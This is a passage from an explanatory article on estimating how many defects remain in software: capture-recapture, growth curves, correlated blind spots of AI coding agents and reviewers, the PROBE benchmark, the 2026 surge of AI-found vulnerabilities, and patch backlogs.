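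At least two projects have already applied capture-recapture to AI reviewers. Theodoro cites a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima that estimates how complete an AI security audit is by treating several ways of looking at the code as separate reviewers. Another project, by Parit Kansal, used AI judges to count wrong labels in data. Its intervals were valid but so wide that the estimate was no better than counting the errors found. Theodoro also cites Eick's study and a 2004 review by Petersson and colleagues, which covered ten years of research, to support the conclusion that the method fails in software inspections when the reviewers' results depend on each other.

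### Do AI authors and AI reviewers have the same blind spots?

Software engineers studied a version of this question long before AI could write code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. If the versions fail independently, a failure in most of them at once should be extremely rare.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In the 1980s, they had students at two universities write 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the task with each other. On a million random inputs, six programs never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs failed together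 much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee gave a mathematical explanation that needs no contact between the programmers. Some inputs are simply harder to handle correctly than others. For two separately written programs,

chance that both fail = (average chance of failure)² + variance of the chance across inputs.

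The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than independence would predict.

The same formula gives the 41 missed defects in the earlier example. Each reviewer misses half of all defects on average, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 0.5², or 25%, of the defects. But the chance of missing a defect is 0.1 for the easy half and 0.9 for the hard half, which gives a variance of 0.16. Adding this to 0.25 gives 0.41, or 41%.

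In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI-written programs. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

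One geometric mistake caused many of the shared failures. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through the corners has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains all three.

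Using a different coding tool helped only a little. Among the pairs of failing programs that Ron and colleagues could compare, 65% of pairs from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and voting easily removes that kind of failure. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

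*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models solved 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that programs that failed independently would have produced. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%. The choice of model made much more difference than the programming language or the style of the prompt.

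Models also make the same mistakes outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, by Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, lists shared data, designs and prompts among the reasons models make the same mistakes.

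Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the agreement somewhat, because there are only a few wrong answers to choose from. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, which is more worrying for capture-recapture. As models improve, they may miss fewer defects, but the defects they miss may overlap more.

None of these experiments directly measures whether a model overlooks, as a reviewer, the mistakes it makes as an author, but there is good reason to expect it. An agent often checks its own code before submitting it, so the defects that remain are the ones it failed to notice. Suppose its first draft has the same 50 easy and 50 hard defects as before, and it fixes 45 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones. A reviewer with the same strengths would have found half of the original defects, but finds only 9 of the remaining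 50. Two such reviewers would together find about 14, and the estimate from their overlap would be 18 defects in total.

This may partly explain the Wisconsin study, where agents audited their version of `make` for more than 20 rounds without discovering that it couldn't build much.

### Which detectors should a team pair?

Choosing the two most different reviewers can also make the estimate far too high. Suppose one reviewer finds 90% of memory errors and 10% of logic errors, and another does the reverse. If a program has 50 of each, each reviewer finds 50 defects, and they have only 9 in common. Together they find 91 of the 100 defects, but the estimated total is 278, which implies that they missed 187 defects instead of 9.

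The odds ratio measures how far two detectors are from independence. It is the actual number of defects that both missed divided by the estimated number. A ratio of 1 means the detectors are independent. If it is above 1, they tend to miss the same defects and the estimate is too low. If it is below 1, they tend to miss different defects and the estimate is too high.

| Pair of detectors | Estimated missed by both | Actually missed by both | Ratio |
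|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, easy and hard defects (invented) | 2 | 41 | 21 |
| Two runs of one AI reviewer, from Farrag | 0.5 | 47 | over 90 |
| Two reviewers with opposite strengths (invented) | 187 | 9 | 0.05 |
| Activity logs and final state, from Theodoro | 22 | 23 | about 1 |

The last row comes from Theodoro's live experiment, which replayed recorded agent sessions and briefly shut down the systems that deliver the activity logs. The interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical problems, and counting those as failures would lower the rate to 90%.

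Theodoro made this work by combining the two activity logs into one list, because the same outage could affect both, and comparing that list with a different kind of record, the final state of the system. The final state missed about 40% of the actions because later actions had overwritten or undone them. But outages struck those actions about as often as any others, so the final state showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the rest. When Theodoro compared the two activity logs with each other instead, the interval contained the true value in only 10 of the 277 runs.

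For code, a team could merge the defects found by all its AI reviewers into one list and compare it with the defects found by running the program, for example through fuzz tests or user reports of failures. AI reviewers miss defects because of what they know and how they read code, while running the program misses defects when the right input never comes up. These causes overlap somewhat, since a reviewer may also fail to think of an unusual input, but two models have far more in common. This pairing probably comes closest to independence, though its ratio on AI-written code still has to be measured.

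Both detectors must be able to find the same kinds of defects. Fuzz tests find crashes and hangs, so the team should compare their results only with the crashes and hangs on the reviewers' list. The same applies to pairing an AI reviewer with static analysis. In Snyk's benchmark, every Claude configuration found all the command injections on the list, but only 8% to 48% of the missing resource limits, such as a cap on how many requests a user can make. Estimating each kind of flaw separately avoids mixing easy kinds with hard ones, but makes each list shorter.

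Two different AI models are a weaker pair, and two runs of the same model are the weakest. A team with no better pair should remove false alarms, treat the result as a minimum, and use planted defects to estimate the ratio. For Ana and Ben's lists, a ratio of 1 gives an estimate of 4 missed defects, a ratio of 5 gives 20, and a ratio of 21, as in the example with easy and hard defects, gives 84.

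## What happens when both methods are tried on the same code?

Comparing growth curves with overlap estimates requires code that has a long record of repairs and that several reviewers have searched separately. PROBE, the benchmark that Paina and colleagues published in October 2026, provides both. It covers 1.14 million lines of code in 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. Nobody has established that AI wrote any of this code, so the benchmark tests the estimation methods but can't show how many defects AI leaves behind.

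### Two lists of defects

Paina and colleagues used language models to go through the 13,254 commits that the projects received over the next 18 months. They found 4,296 commits that corrected faulty behavior and extracted 4,763 candidate defects from them. Nearly half of these defects either were in code that did not exist in January 2025 or appeared only after a later change. Removing these and merging duplicates left 2,457 defects, or 2.2 per thousand lines. The number per project ranged from 3 to 512.

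Ten AI models then searched the January code without access to the internet or the projects' later history. The models reported almost nothing when they had to audit a whole project in one session. GPT-5.6 Luna produced 65 findings across all 20 projects, and Claude Sonnet 5 produced 86. The researchers therefore divided the code into 740 portions and gave each its own session. The models then found roughly ten times as many of the maintainers' defects, and the best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, found 20.8% of them.

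Luna reported more problems at higher effort settings, but about 7% of its reports matched the maintainers' list at every setting. At the highest setting, it reported 6,636 problems instead of 2,027 and found 17.3% of the maintainers' defects instead of 5.3%.

Most of the other 93% were also real defects. Paina and colleagues took 100 findings from each of nine models and had a panel of AI agents try to demonstrate each problem on the January code. The panel confirmed 85% of the findings on which it reached a verdict. One of the researchers also graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and was unsure about 43. The researcher and the panel both reached a verdict on 131 findings and disagreed on nine, all of which the panel accepted and the researcher rejected. The researcher accepted 79% of the 131 and the panel 85%, so the true share may be slightly lower than 85%.

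Two of the authors work at LogicStar, which sells coding-agent services and measures how well customers' agents perform, and a third co-founded it. They have a commercial interest in the subject, though not an obvious one in these results.

### Three curves, three totals

Paina and colleagues fitted growth curves to the repair dates, but measured time in bug-fixing commits instead of days. The number of these commits varied from 175 to 378 a month, so if time had been counted in days, a month with little bug-fixing could have made defects look scarce. The commit count increases only when maintainers fix something, so it roughly measures their effort.

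The comparison used three curves. The exponential has the same form as Goel-Okumoto, with a constant hazard for every defect. The Weibull curve lets the hazard rise or fall over time, and the lognormal allows a very long tail of late repairs. The comparison excludes three projects with very few defects, so the curves cover 2,445 of the 2,457 defects.

Paina and colleagues checked the curves by fitting them to the first half of each project's bug-fixing commits and predicting how many of the 2,445 repairs would come in the second half. The table shows the results of that test and the forecasts from the full 18 months. The forecast for the next nine months is calculated here from the published parameters, and the other figures are theirs.

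| | Exponential | Weibull | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-half repairs predicted (actual: 1,049) | 928 | 957 | 1,008 |
| Further repairs in the next nine months | 810 | 820 | 880 |
| Total repaired within 5 years | 5,195 | 5,326 | 5,884 |
| Total repaired within 10 years | 7,197 | 7,471 | 9,389 |
| Total repaired eventually | 13,030 | 15,089 | 747,859 |

The lognormal did best in the test, but its eventual total implies two defects for every three lines of code. The test was also easier than a real forecast because the researchers gave each curve the full number of repairs and tested only its predictions of when they happened. They conclude that the data provide a lower bound of 2,445 and no upper bound. A curve on which all repairs stopped in July 2026 would fit the 18 months equally well. Theodoro notes that capture-recapture can't estimate a hidden total without an assumption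 that the data can't test, and the same is true of these curves.

Over nine months, the choice of curve hardly matters. The ten-year figures are also fairly close, but this is partly because Paina and colleagues made the same doubtful assumption in all three curves, that the same parameters fit every project. In the exponential version, each bug-fixing commit repairs an average of 0.112% of a project's remaining defects, whether the project is large or small.

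Applying that rate to individual projects gives strange results. Maintainers of LiquidJS, which fills in templates for web pages, made 33 bug-fixing commits and repaired 32 of the January defects. At 0.112% per commit, they would have repaired only 3.6% of the project's defects, so LiquidJS would have started with about 880 defects in 5,900 lines, or about one for every seven lines. Maintainers of sqlglot, which translates database queries, made 979 bug-fixing commits and repaired 512 defects. By the same calculation, sqlglot would have started with only about 770 defects, although it has more than eight times as much code.

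The 13 projects with the fewest bug-fixing commits account for 41% of the repairs used in the fit but about 81% of the exponential curve's eventual total. Fitting each project separately would avoid the assumption, but many projects have too few repairs for that.

The estimated rate also fell as more data came in. The exponential curve gave 0.190% per commit when fitted to the first half of the data, compared with 0.112% when fitted to all of it. One would expect this drop if maintainers repaired the easier defects first.

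### Ten searches by one model

The most useful data for the overlap method come from Luna, which searched all 20 projects ten times at medium effort. After Paina and colleagues merged duplicates, an average run contained 2,636 findings, and a second run repeated 57% of them.

They did not calculate a total from two runs, but it is easy to do. The two lists have about 1,500 findings in common, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is

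2,636 × 2,636 / 1,500 ≈ 4,600.

Two runs together would have found about 3,800 of these, leaving about 800 undiscovered. Later runs showed that this estimate was far too low. Luna had reported 5,689 distinct findings after five runs and 7,472 after ten.

Using all ten runs doesn't help if the analyst still assumes that every finding is equally easy to make. The best-fitting model of that kind gives each finding a 34.8% chance of appearing in any one run and puts the total at 7,577, leaving only about 100 still to be found. Under that model, the last five runs should have added about 800 new findings, but they added almost 1,800. Practically no finding should have appeared in all ten runs either, but Luna had a stable core of findings that it made repeatedly. Paina and colleagues decisively rejected the model.

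The model that did fit is a stable-beta process. Each finding has its own chance of appearing in a run. Some are almost certain to appear, and there are infinitely many increasingly rare ones. With the published parameters, about 550 findings should appear in all ten runs and about 2,950 in only one. The tenth run should add about 300 new findings, and another ten runs about 2,200 more. The total grows more and more slowly but without limit, so under this model there is no finite total to estimate.

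A finite program can't contain infinitely many defects, so if the list grew forever, false alarms would eventually make up nearly all of it, as Paina and colleagues point out. However, we can't tell from ten runs whether the list would grow forever or just get very long. The fit is good evidence that many rare findings remain, but it doesn't show how many of them are real.

False alarms also inflate the estimate from two runs. The panel judged 89% of Luna's findings valid, which would leave about 2,350 real defects per run. If false alarms recur as often as real defects, removing them lowers the estimate from 4,600 to about 4,100. If they never recur, it falls to about 3,700. The corrected estimate may be closer to 3,700, because in the benchmark by Tal and colleagues, reports outside the reference list recurred much less often than those on it. However, the model tends to miss the same defects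 in each run, and this lowers the estimate by much more than false alarms raise it.

A more restricted search can produce a finite pool that still isn't the number of defects. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at IBM that turns past vulnerabilities into 1,033 rules and has AI agents check the places in a program where a rule might apply. Ten identical runs on Pillow, a Python image library, flagged 243 different places, 56 of them in every run. The estimated pool was 302, but the researchers warn against reading it as the true number of vulnerabilities. At best, it covers what this system could find with these rules.

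### One model against the maintainers

Comparing an AI model with the maintainers gives a much larger total. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 5,019 findings. If 85% were valid, it found about 4,270 real defects. It also found 15.2% of the defects on the maintainers' list. If it found the same share of all the other defects in the code, then

estimated total = 4,270 / 0.152 ≈ 28,000.

That is about 25 defects per thousand lines and more than 11 times as many as maintainers repaired in 18 months. Paina and colleagues do not give this estimate, but their results allow the same calculation for nine models. Here are five of them, this time with each model's own share of valid findings:

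| Model | Findings | Judged valid | Maintainers' defects found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,472 | 64% | 7.9% | 28,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5,019 | 94% | 15.2% | 31,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2,774 | 89% | 7.6% | 32,000 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8,372 | 71% | 15.9% | 37,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 6,675 | 95% | 16.9% | 38,000 |

The estimates for the other four models are also between 28,000 and 38,000. Different models tend to find the same defects, so this agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Other models found one of the maintainers' defects 5% of the time when Luna had missed it in all nine runs, and 87% of the time when Luna had found it in all nine. A mistake in the method would therefore affect all nine estimates in much the same way.

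Luna's two totals, 4,600 and 32,000, come from the same kind of run. A second Luna run finds 57% of what the first one found, but only 7.6% of what maintainers repaired. Luna is much better at repeating its earlier findings than at finding defects in general, so the smaller total is certainly too low.

The larger total may be too high because models and maintainers find different types of defects, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. Paina and colleagues sorted the defects into 33 types. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the models' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' repairs. Code that handled some kinds of valid input but not another, such as a date written in a less common format, made up 7.7% of the models' findings and 18.0% of the maintainers' repairs. Maintainers also repaired more defects that appear only on a particular system or that someone has to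 notice on the screen.

Defects that are easy for both models and maintainers to find would instead make the estimate too low. If there were many of these, the models should have done better on the defects that maintainers repaired first, but Paina and colleagues found no clear sign of that. Only DeepSeek found noticeably more of the early ones, and the difference was no longer significant after they corrected for having tested 27 runs. This evidence is indirect, because the order of repairs also depends on what maintainers considered urgent. It suggests that 28,000 is more likely to be too high than too low for the defects that either the models or the maintainers could find. The estimate doesn't include defects that neither could find.

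Takamatsu and colleagues describe the same problem in an earlier attempt to count citations. One method searched for citations by label and another by name. Authors usually use one or the other, so only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name. This small overlap inflated the estimated total, while differences in how easy the citations were to find lowered it. Without a true count, nobody could tell which effect was larger.

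Errors in either list also inflate the PROBE estimate. Removing DeepSeek's false alarms lowered the total from 33,000 to 28,000, based on the panel's judgment that 85% of DeepSeek's reports were real. Using the human grader's figure of 79% instead would lower it to 26,000. A human check of a sample suggested that 12% of the maintainers' list is also wrong. If so, and if the model found none of those entries, the estimate falls from 28,000 to about 25,000.

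These corrections are small compared with the gap between the overlap estimate and the growth curves. Some of that gap arises because the curves cover only defects that maintainers would eventually repair, while the overlap estimate also includes those they would leave alone. For sqlglot, DeepSeek's findings suggest a total of about 3,000 defects, roughly four times the exponential curve's 770. This could mean that maintainers will never repair most of them.

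But for LiquidJS, the overlap method estimates that only about 200 defects exist, while the curve predicts that maintainers will repair 880. Maintainers can't repair more defects than exist, so at least one of the estimates must be badly wrong. The curve is more likely to be wrong, because it implies an implausible one defect for every seven lines. The overlap estimates are also rough, because DeepSeek found only 20 of the maintainers' defects in sqlglot and 17 in LiquidJS.

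### Stronger models and different detectors

Newer models may find a larger share of the defects. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes a test with 21 known logic errors in four projects, including the database SQLite. Given only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one error, Claude Opus 4.5 five and Claude Mythos 5.2 fifteen. The test was small and each model had three attempts per error, so the scores aren't comparable with those from PROBE.

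The test also hints at why models miss defects. An earlier version, Mythos 5, found 11 of the errors from the code alone, but 20 when the researchers told it which rule the code was supposed to follow. Maintainers often learn such rules from users who complain that something doesn't work as expected, while a model given only the code has to guess them.

A study by the security company Echo, reported in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026), found much less agreement between models than Paina and colleagues did. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 searched three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false positives, 121 possible issues remained. One was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 were each found by only one. Chao's estimator would give a total of about 370.

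If each search covers only a small part of what a model could find, two runs of the same model would also have few findings in common, so the small overlap between the three models doesn't show that they have different blind spots. That would require evidence that two different models overlap less than two runs of one model, which the figures Mitchell reports don't provide.

Pairing an AI reviewer with a tool that runs the program should reduce shared blind spots, and Google has tried this on V8, the part of its Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli tests V8 with automatically generated programs. BigSleep is an AI system that reviews newly added code and writes programs to demonstrate the defects it finds. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares their results from April to September 2026. BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%.

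Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that once developers fix a defect reported by one tool, the other can no longer find it. In separate experiments with vulnerabilities reported since 2023, he estimated an overlap of about 60%.

The difference greatly changes the capture-recapture estimate. Suppose both percentages are shares of all the vulnerabilities that the two tools found. One tool found 45 and the other found 37, so an overlap of 25% implies that both tools missed about 36 vulnerabilities, while an overlap of 60% implies that they missed about 3.

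## Does the surge of defects found by AI mean that fewer are left?

BigSleep is one of many AI systems that now search code for vulnerabilities. The number of newly published vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Most get a CVE record, a numbered entry in a public catalog. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records for the year by 13 November. The website CVE.ICU had separately counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

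Even so, the hidden stock shrinks only if people find defects faster than developers add them.

### How big was the rise?

Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google counted 5,045 published vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August. Microsoft's monthly fixes rose much faster. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), Microsoft had averaged around 100 fixes a month a year earlier. It fixed nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities in September, more than 1,400 in October and 1,093 in November. The October batch alone exceeded the 1,261 fixes in all of 2020, the previous record year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credits AI with finding so many.

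Browser developers had similar results. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organizations search their software with its Mythos models. daily.dev's *Project Glasswing*, a summary of an Anthropic update, reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, about ten times as many as with an earlier Claude model.

Forecasters did not expect a rise this steep. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) predicted 59,427 CVE records for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). FIRST raised its forecast to roughly 66,000 mid-year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). By mid-November, the actual count was 50% higher than that. If records keep arriving at August's pace, the year will end at about 115,000 to 117,000, just below the top of February's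 interval.

### More defects, more search or more reporting?

The count goes up when developers introduce more vulnerabilities, when people search harder, and when more of what they find ends up in the catalog. All three probably happened in 2026.

Search seems to have contributed most. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes the majority of the rise to it. The Microsoft and Firefox figures fit that explanation, because their developers could not have added ten times as many vulnerabilities in such a short time. Changes in reporting also contributed. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that GitHub and VulnCheck both expanded their cataloging and added records for old vulnerabilities, which raises the total without any new discoveries.

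One way to separate the causes is to trace each defect to the change that introduced it. Here is an invented project:

| Defects found | In 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In code merged before 2025 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| In code merged during the same year | 200 | 1,200 |

The code of 2024 cannot gain defects later, because any repair counts as new code. The threefold rise in the first row must therefore come from more search or more reporting. If these had the same effect on new code, the 200 would have become about 600. People found 1,200, so developers probably introduced about twice as many defects in 2026 as in 2025, because they wrote either more code or worse code.

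This calculation fails if bug finders search new code harder than old code, as BigSleep does. Tracing is also incomplete because most advisories have no known fix to trace back from, as Georgia Tech's researchers found.

The other way is to keep the search constant. A researcher could run one AI model, with the same instructions and budget, on a project as it stood in January 2024, 2025 and 2026. If the model finds fewer defects each time, fewer of the defects it can find remain.

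Maintainers can spoil this test by using the same model to clean up their code. Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden defects and the model can find 400 of them. Once the maintainers have fixed those 400, the model finds nothing in the next version, although 600 defects remain. The researcher should therefore measure with a model that the maintainers did not use. Its training data should also end before the oldest version, or it may recognize published vulnerabilities instead of finding them.

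Testing the chosen model on past vulnerabilities can help show how well it finds defects. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports a test of the company's own AI search system on vulnerabilities confirmed over the previous five years. The system found 96% of those in one Windows component and all of those in another. But like planted defects taken from a project's history, these vulnerabilities were probably easier to find than the ones still hidden.

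### What a jump in search does to a growth curve

Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden defects and developers add no more. For six months, people find 2% of the remaining defects each month. Then they adopt a strong AI model and find 10% a month.

| Period | Share found per month | Found | Still hidden at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 2% | 114 | 886 |
| Next six months | 10% | 415 | 471 |
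| Third six months, if the search continues | 10% | 221 | 250 |
| Third six months, if the search drops back | 2% | 54 | 417 |

After a year, the number of defects found per half-year has risen from 114 to 415, while the number still hidden has fallen by more than half. A growth curve can't show this fall. The two-period formula gives no estimate from those two counts. If the search continues at the new pace, the next count is 221, and the formula correctly gives 250 remaining defects from 415 and 221, but only a year after the jump.

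The error is largest if the team stops paying for the AI model. The counts are then 415 and 54, and the formula gives an estimate of 8 remaining defects when there are 417. Microsoft's drop from more than 1,400 fixes in October to 1,093 in November could likewise mean that fewer vulnerabilities remain, that people searched less, or that fewer fixes were ready.

The example also assumes that the new model finds the same defects faster. But a stronger model finds some defects that the earlier one would never have found, so the curve may start again with every major new model.

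### Can software run out of vulnerabilities?

Security researchers were debating this question long before AI could find vulnerabilities. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla asked whether finding and fixing them was worthwhile. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the vulnerability is, and many users are slow to install the fix. The benefit is that attackers lose the chance to find that vulnerability first. But if a program has thousands of others, an attacker would probably never have found that one and can easily use another. The benefit is therefore much larger if a program has few enough vulnerabilities that fixing them substantially reduces the number left. Rescorla examined how often people found vulnerabilities as programs aged and saw no clear evidence of a decline.

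A year later, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found a decline. They studied 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its careful security reviews, over seven and a half years, and traced each reported vulnerability to the version that introduced it. They found that 62% of the vulnerabilities were already in the first version. Reports of those old vulnerabilities declined slowly, and it took at least 2.6 years to find half of them. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people had searched, so some of the decline may reflect less interest in the old code.

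Aas (2026) is much more optimistic about well-funded projects. Josh Aas heads the nonprofit behind Prossimo, which promotes programming languages that prevent memory errors. He argues that each program has a finite number of vulnerabilities, and guesses that projects with enough money and motivation could remove as many as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. His main example is Firefox. Most other projects lack the money, time or interest, and he expects attacks on them to become trivially easy.

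Both of his predictions could come true while the total number of vulnerabilities hardly changes. If 100 projects have the same number of vulnerabilities and ten projects remove 95% of theirs, the total falls by 9.5%. Anthropic says it has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. That is a tiny fraction of all projects, although it includes many of the most widely used ones.

The 95% is a guess, and the evidence suggests that a thorough search takes many attempts. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes an AI system that the internet company uses to search its own code. A single run of an early version found only about half the defects that several runs found, and mostly the simpler ones. Later runs of the full system still turn up new defects. In PROBE, too, one model's list of findings was still growing after ten runs.

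Rediscovery is a better sign of depletion. If few vulnerabilities are left, different searchers should keep finding the same ones. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that this is happening more often but gives no figures. But models with similar training may find the same vulnerabilities first even when thousands of others remain.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the duplicates marked in Anthropic's public list of findings rose from 2 to about 1,670 between September and November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the rise shows that Anthropic had counted many of its findings twice. VulnCheck takes the rise as a sign that other people are finding the same vulnerabilities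 first, but it is little evidence of what others have found.

More frequent rediscovery weakens Rescorla's argument even without depletion. Attackers can use the same models as defenders, so a vulnerability that one model has found is more likely than average to be the next one an attacker finds. That makes it worth fixing even if thousands of others remain.

In a heavily searched project such as Firefox, the vulnerabilities that today's models can find are probably getting scarcer. Nobody has shown that this is also true of the vulnerabilities they miss, or of software in general.

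### Found but not fixed

Between its discovery and its repair, a defect waits in a queue of known defects:

queue next month = queue this month + defects found − defects fixed or dismissed.

AI has moved many defects from the hidden stock to the queue, and Anthropic (2026) publishes unusually detailed figures on its own part in this. By 2 November, its models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, some of them without an outside review, and knew of 629 that had since been patched. Openwall (2026) quotes the same page as it stood in May:

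| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the queue tripled. Maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the queue even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The number of reports probably grew even faster than the table shows, because Anthropic removed many duplicates from its totals in November.

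VulnCheck's count is bleaker. It found only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, just 15 of them added since September. The list probably lags behind the real number of fixes. VulnCheck's own search found 442 CVE records for vulnerabilities that Anthropic discovered, about twice the number of listed fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the list covers only open-source projects, so it omits defects that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software.

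Some reports in the queue are false alarms or trivial problems. VulnCheck was able to examine 34 reports that an Anthropic service had sent, without human review, to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. The 94.2% figure is also generous because it counts real defects that were already known or that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

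The queue is also longer than maintainers know. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers, partly because it lacked the capacity to report more. Some of the remaining 4,147 may be duplicates, but maintainers don't know about the rest yet.

### Fixes that add defects

Maintainers are under pressure to fix all this quickly. By May, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down. A serious vulnerability took two weeks to patch on average. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious vulnerabilities 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. That is enough time for a typical patch, but a small team that receives ten reports at once might need longer.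 Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace before sending a project a large batch, and will include a suggested fix where it can.

Hurried fixes are more likely to introduce new defects, and with so many fixes, even a low error rate can add many. If 5% of Microsoft's 5,100 fixes in 2026 each introduced one vulnerability, they would add 255, as many as the company used to fix in two and a half months. New defects also make the cleanup longer. Removing 1,000 defects takes about 1,111 repairs if one repair in ten adds a defect, and 2,000 if every second repair does.

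AI can write the fixes too, but Cloudflare warns that a model left to patch freely may break an unrelated feature or end up "adding dozens of new bugs". Cloudflare's system runs a test that must fail before the fix and pass afterwards, and it blocks the fix if other tests fail. A human must approve every change. A fix can still add a defect that both the tests and the reviewer miss.

A fix can also be too narrow, like the incomplete length check in the Linux kernel. Aas advises developers to search for similar flaws before they release a fix, because attackers will study the fix and search for them too. He also recommends moving to languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors. That would remove those defects without anyone having to find them one by one, but the rewritten code would have new logic errors that nobody had found yet.

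## Can a number of defects be turned into a risk of failure?

Two programs with 100 hidden defects each can carry very different risks, because defects differ in how often people trigger them and how much harm they do. One program may fail every hour and the other once a century. But a forecaster who knows the number of defects and how long the program has been in use can still put an upper limit on its failure rate.

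### Frequent defects and rare ones

The classic evidence is Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. As Zhao recounts, about a third of the defects each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. IBM could observe failures this rare because many customers ran the same products, and 5,000 machines accumulate 5,000 years of use in one year. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, notes that the data set is tiny but one of the few public ones that record usage. IBM had usage records because it charged customers by machine use.

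Zhao calculated that repairing 100 of these "5,000-year" defects would prevent 0.02 failures a year. Repairing one defect that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many. A team can therefore find and repair hundreds of defects without making its program noticeably more reliable. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a fairly small number of defects that often caused failures and that people found early. For code that had been in use for a long time, a typical user did better to install most other fixes only after the defects caused trouble, since a fix can introduce new defects.

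Long test campaigns show the same diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports failure data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

The harm per failure varies just as widely. Suppose one defect garbles an invoice ten times a year, at a cost of $100 each time, and another wipes a customer database once in a thousand years, at a cost of $50 million. The first defect costs $1,000 a year and the second an average of $50,000 a year, although the second will probably never cause a failure while the program is in use. To calculate the expected loss, a forecaster has to multiply each defect's failure rate by the harm per failure and add up the results.

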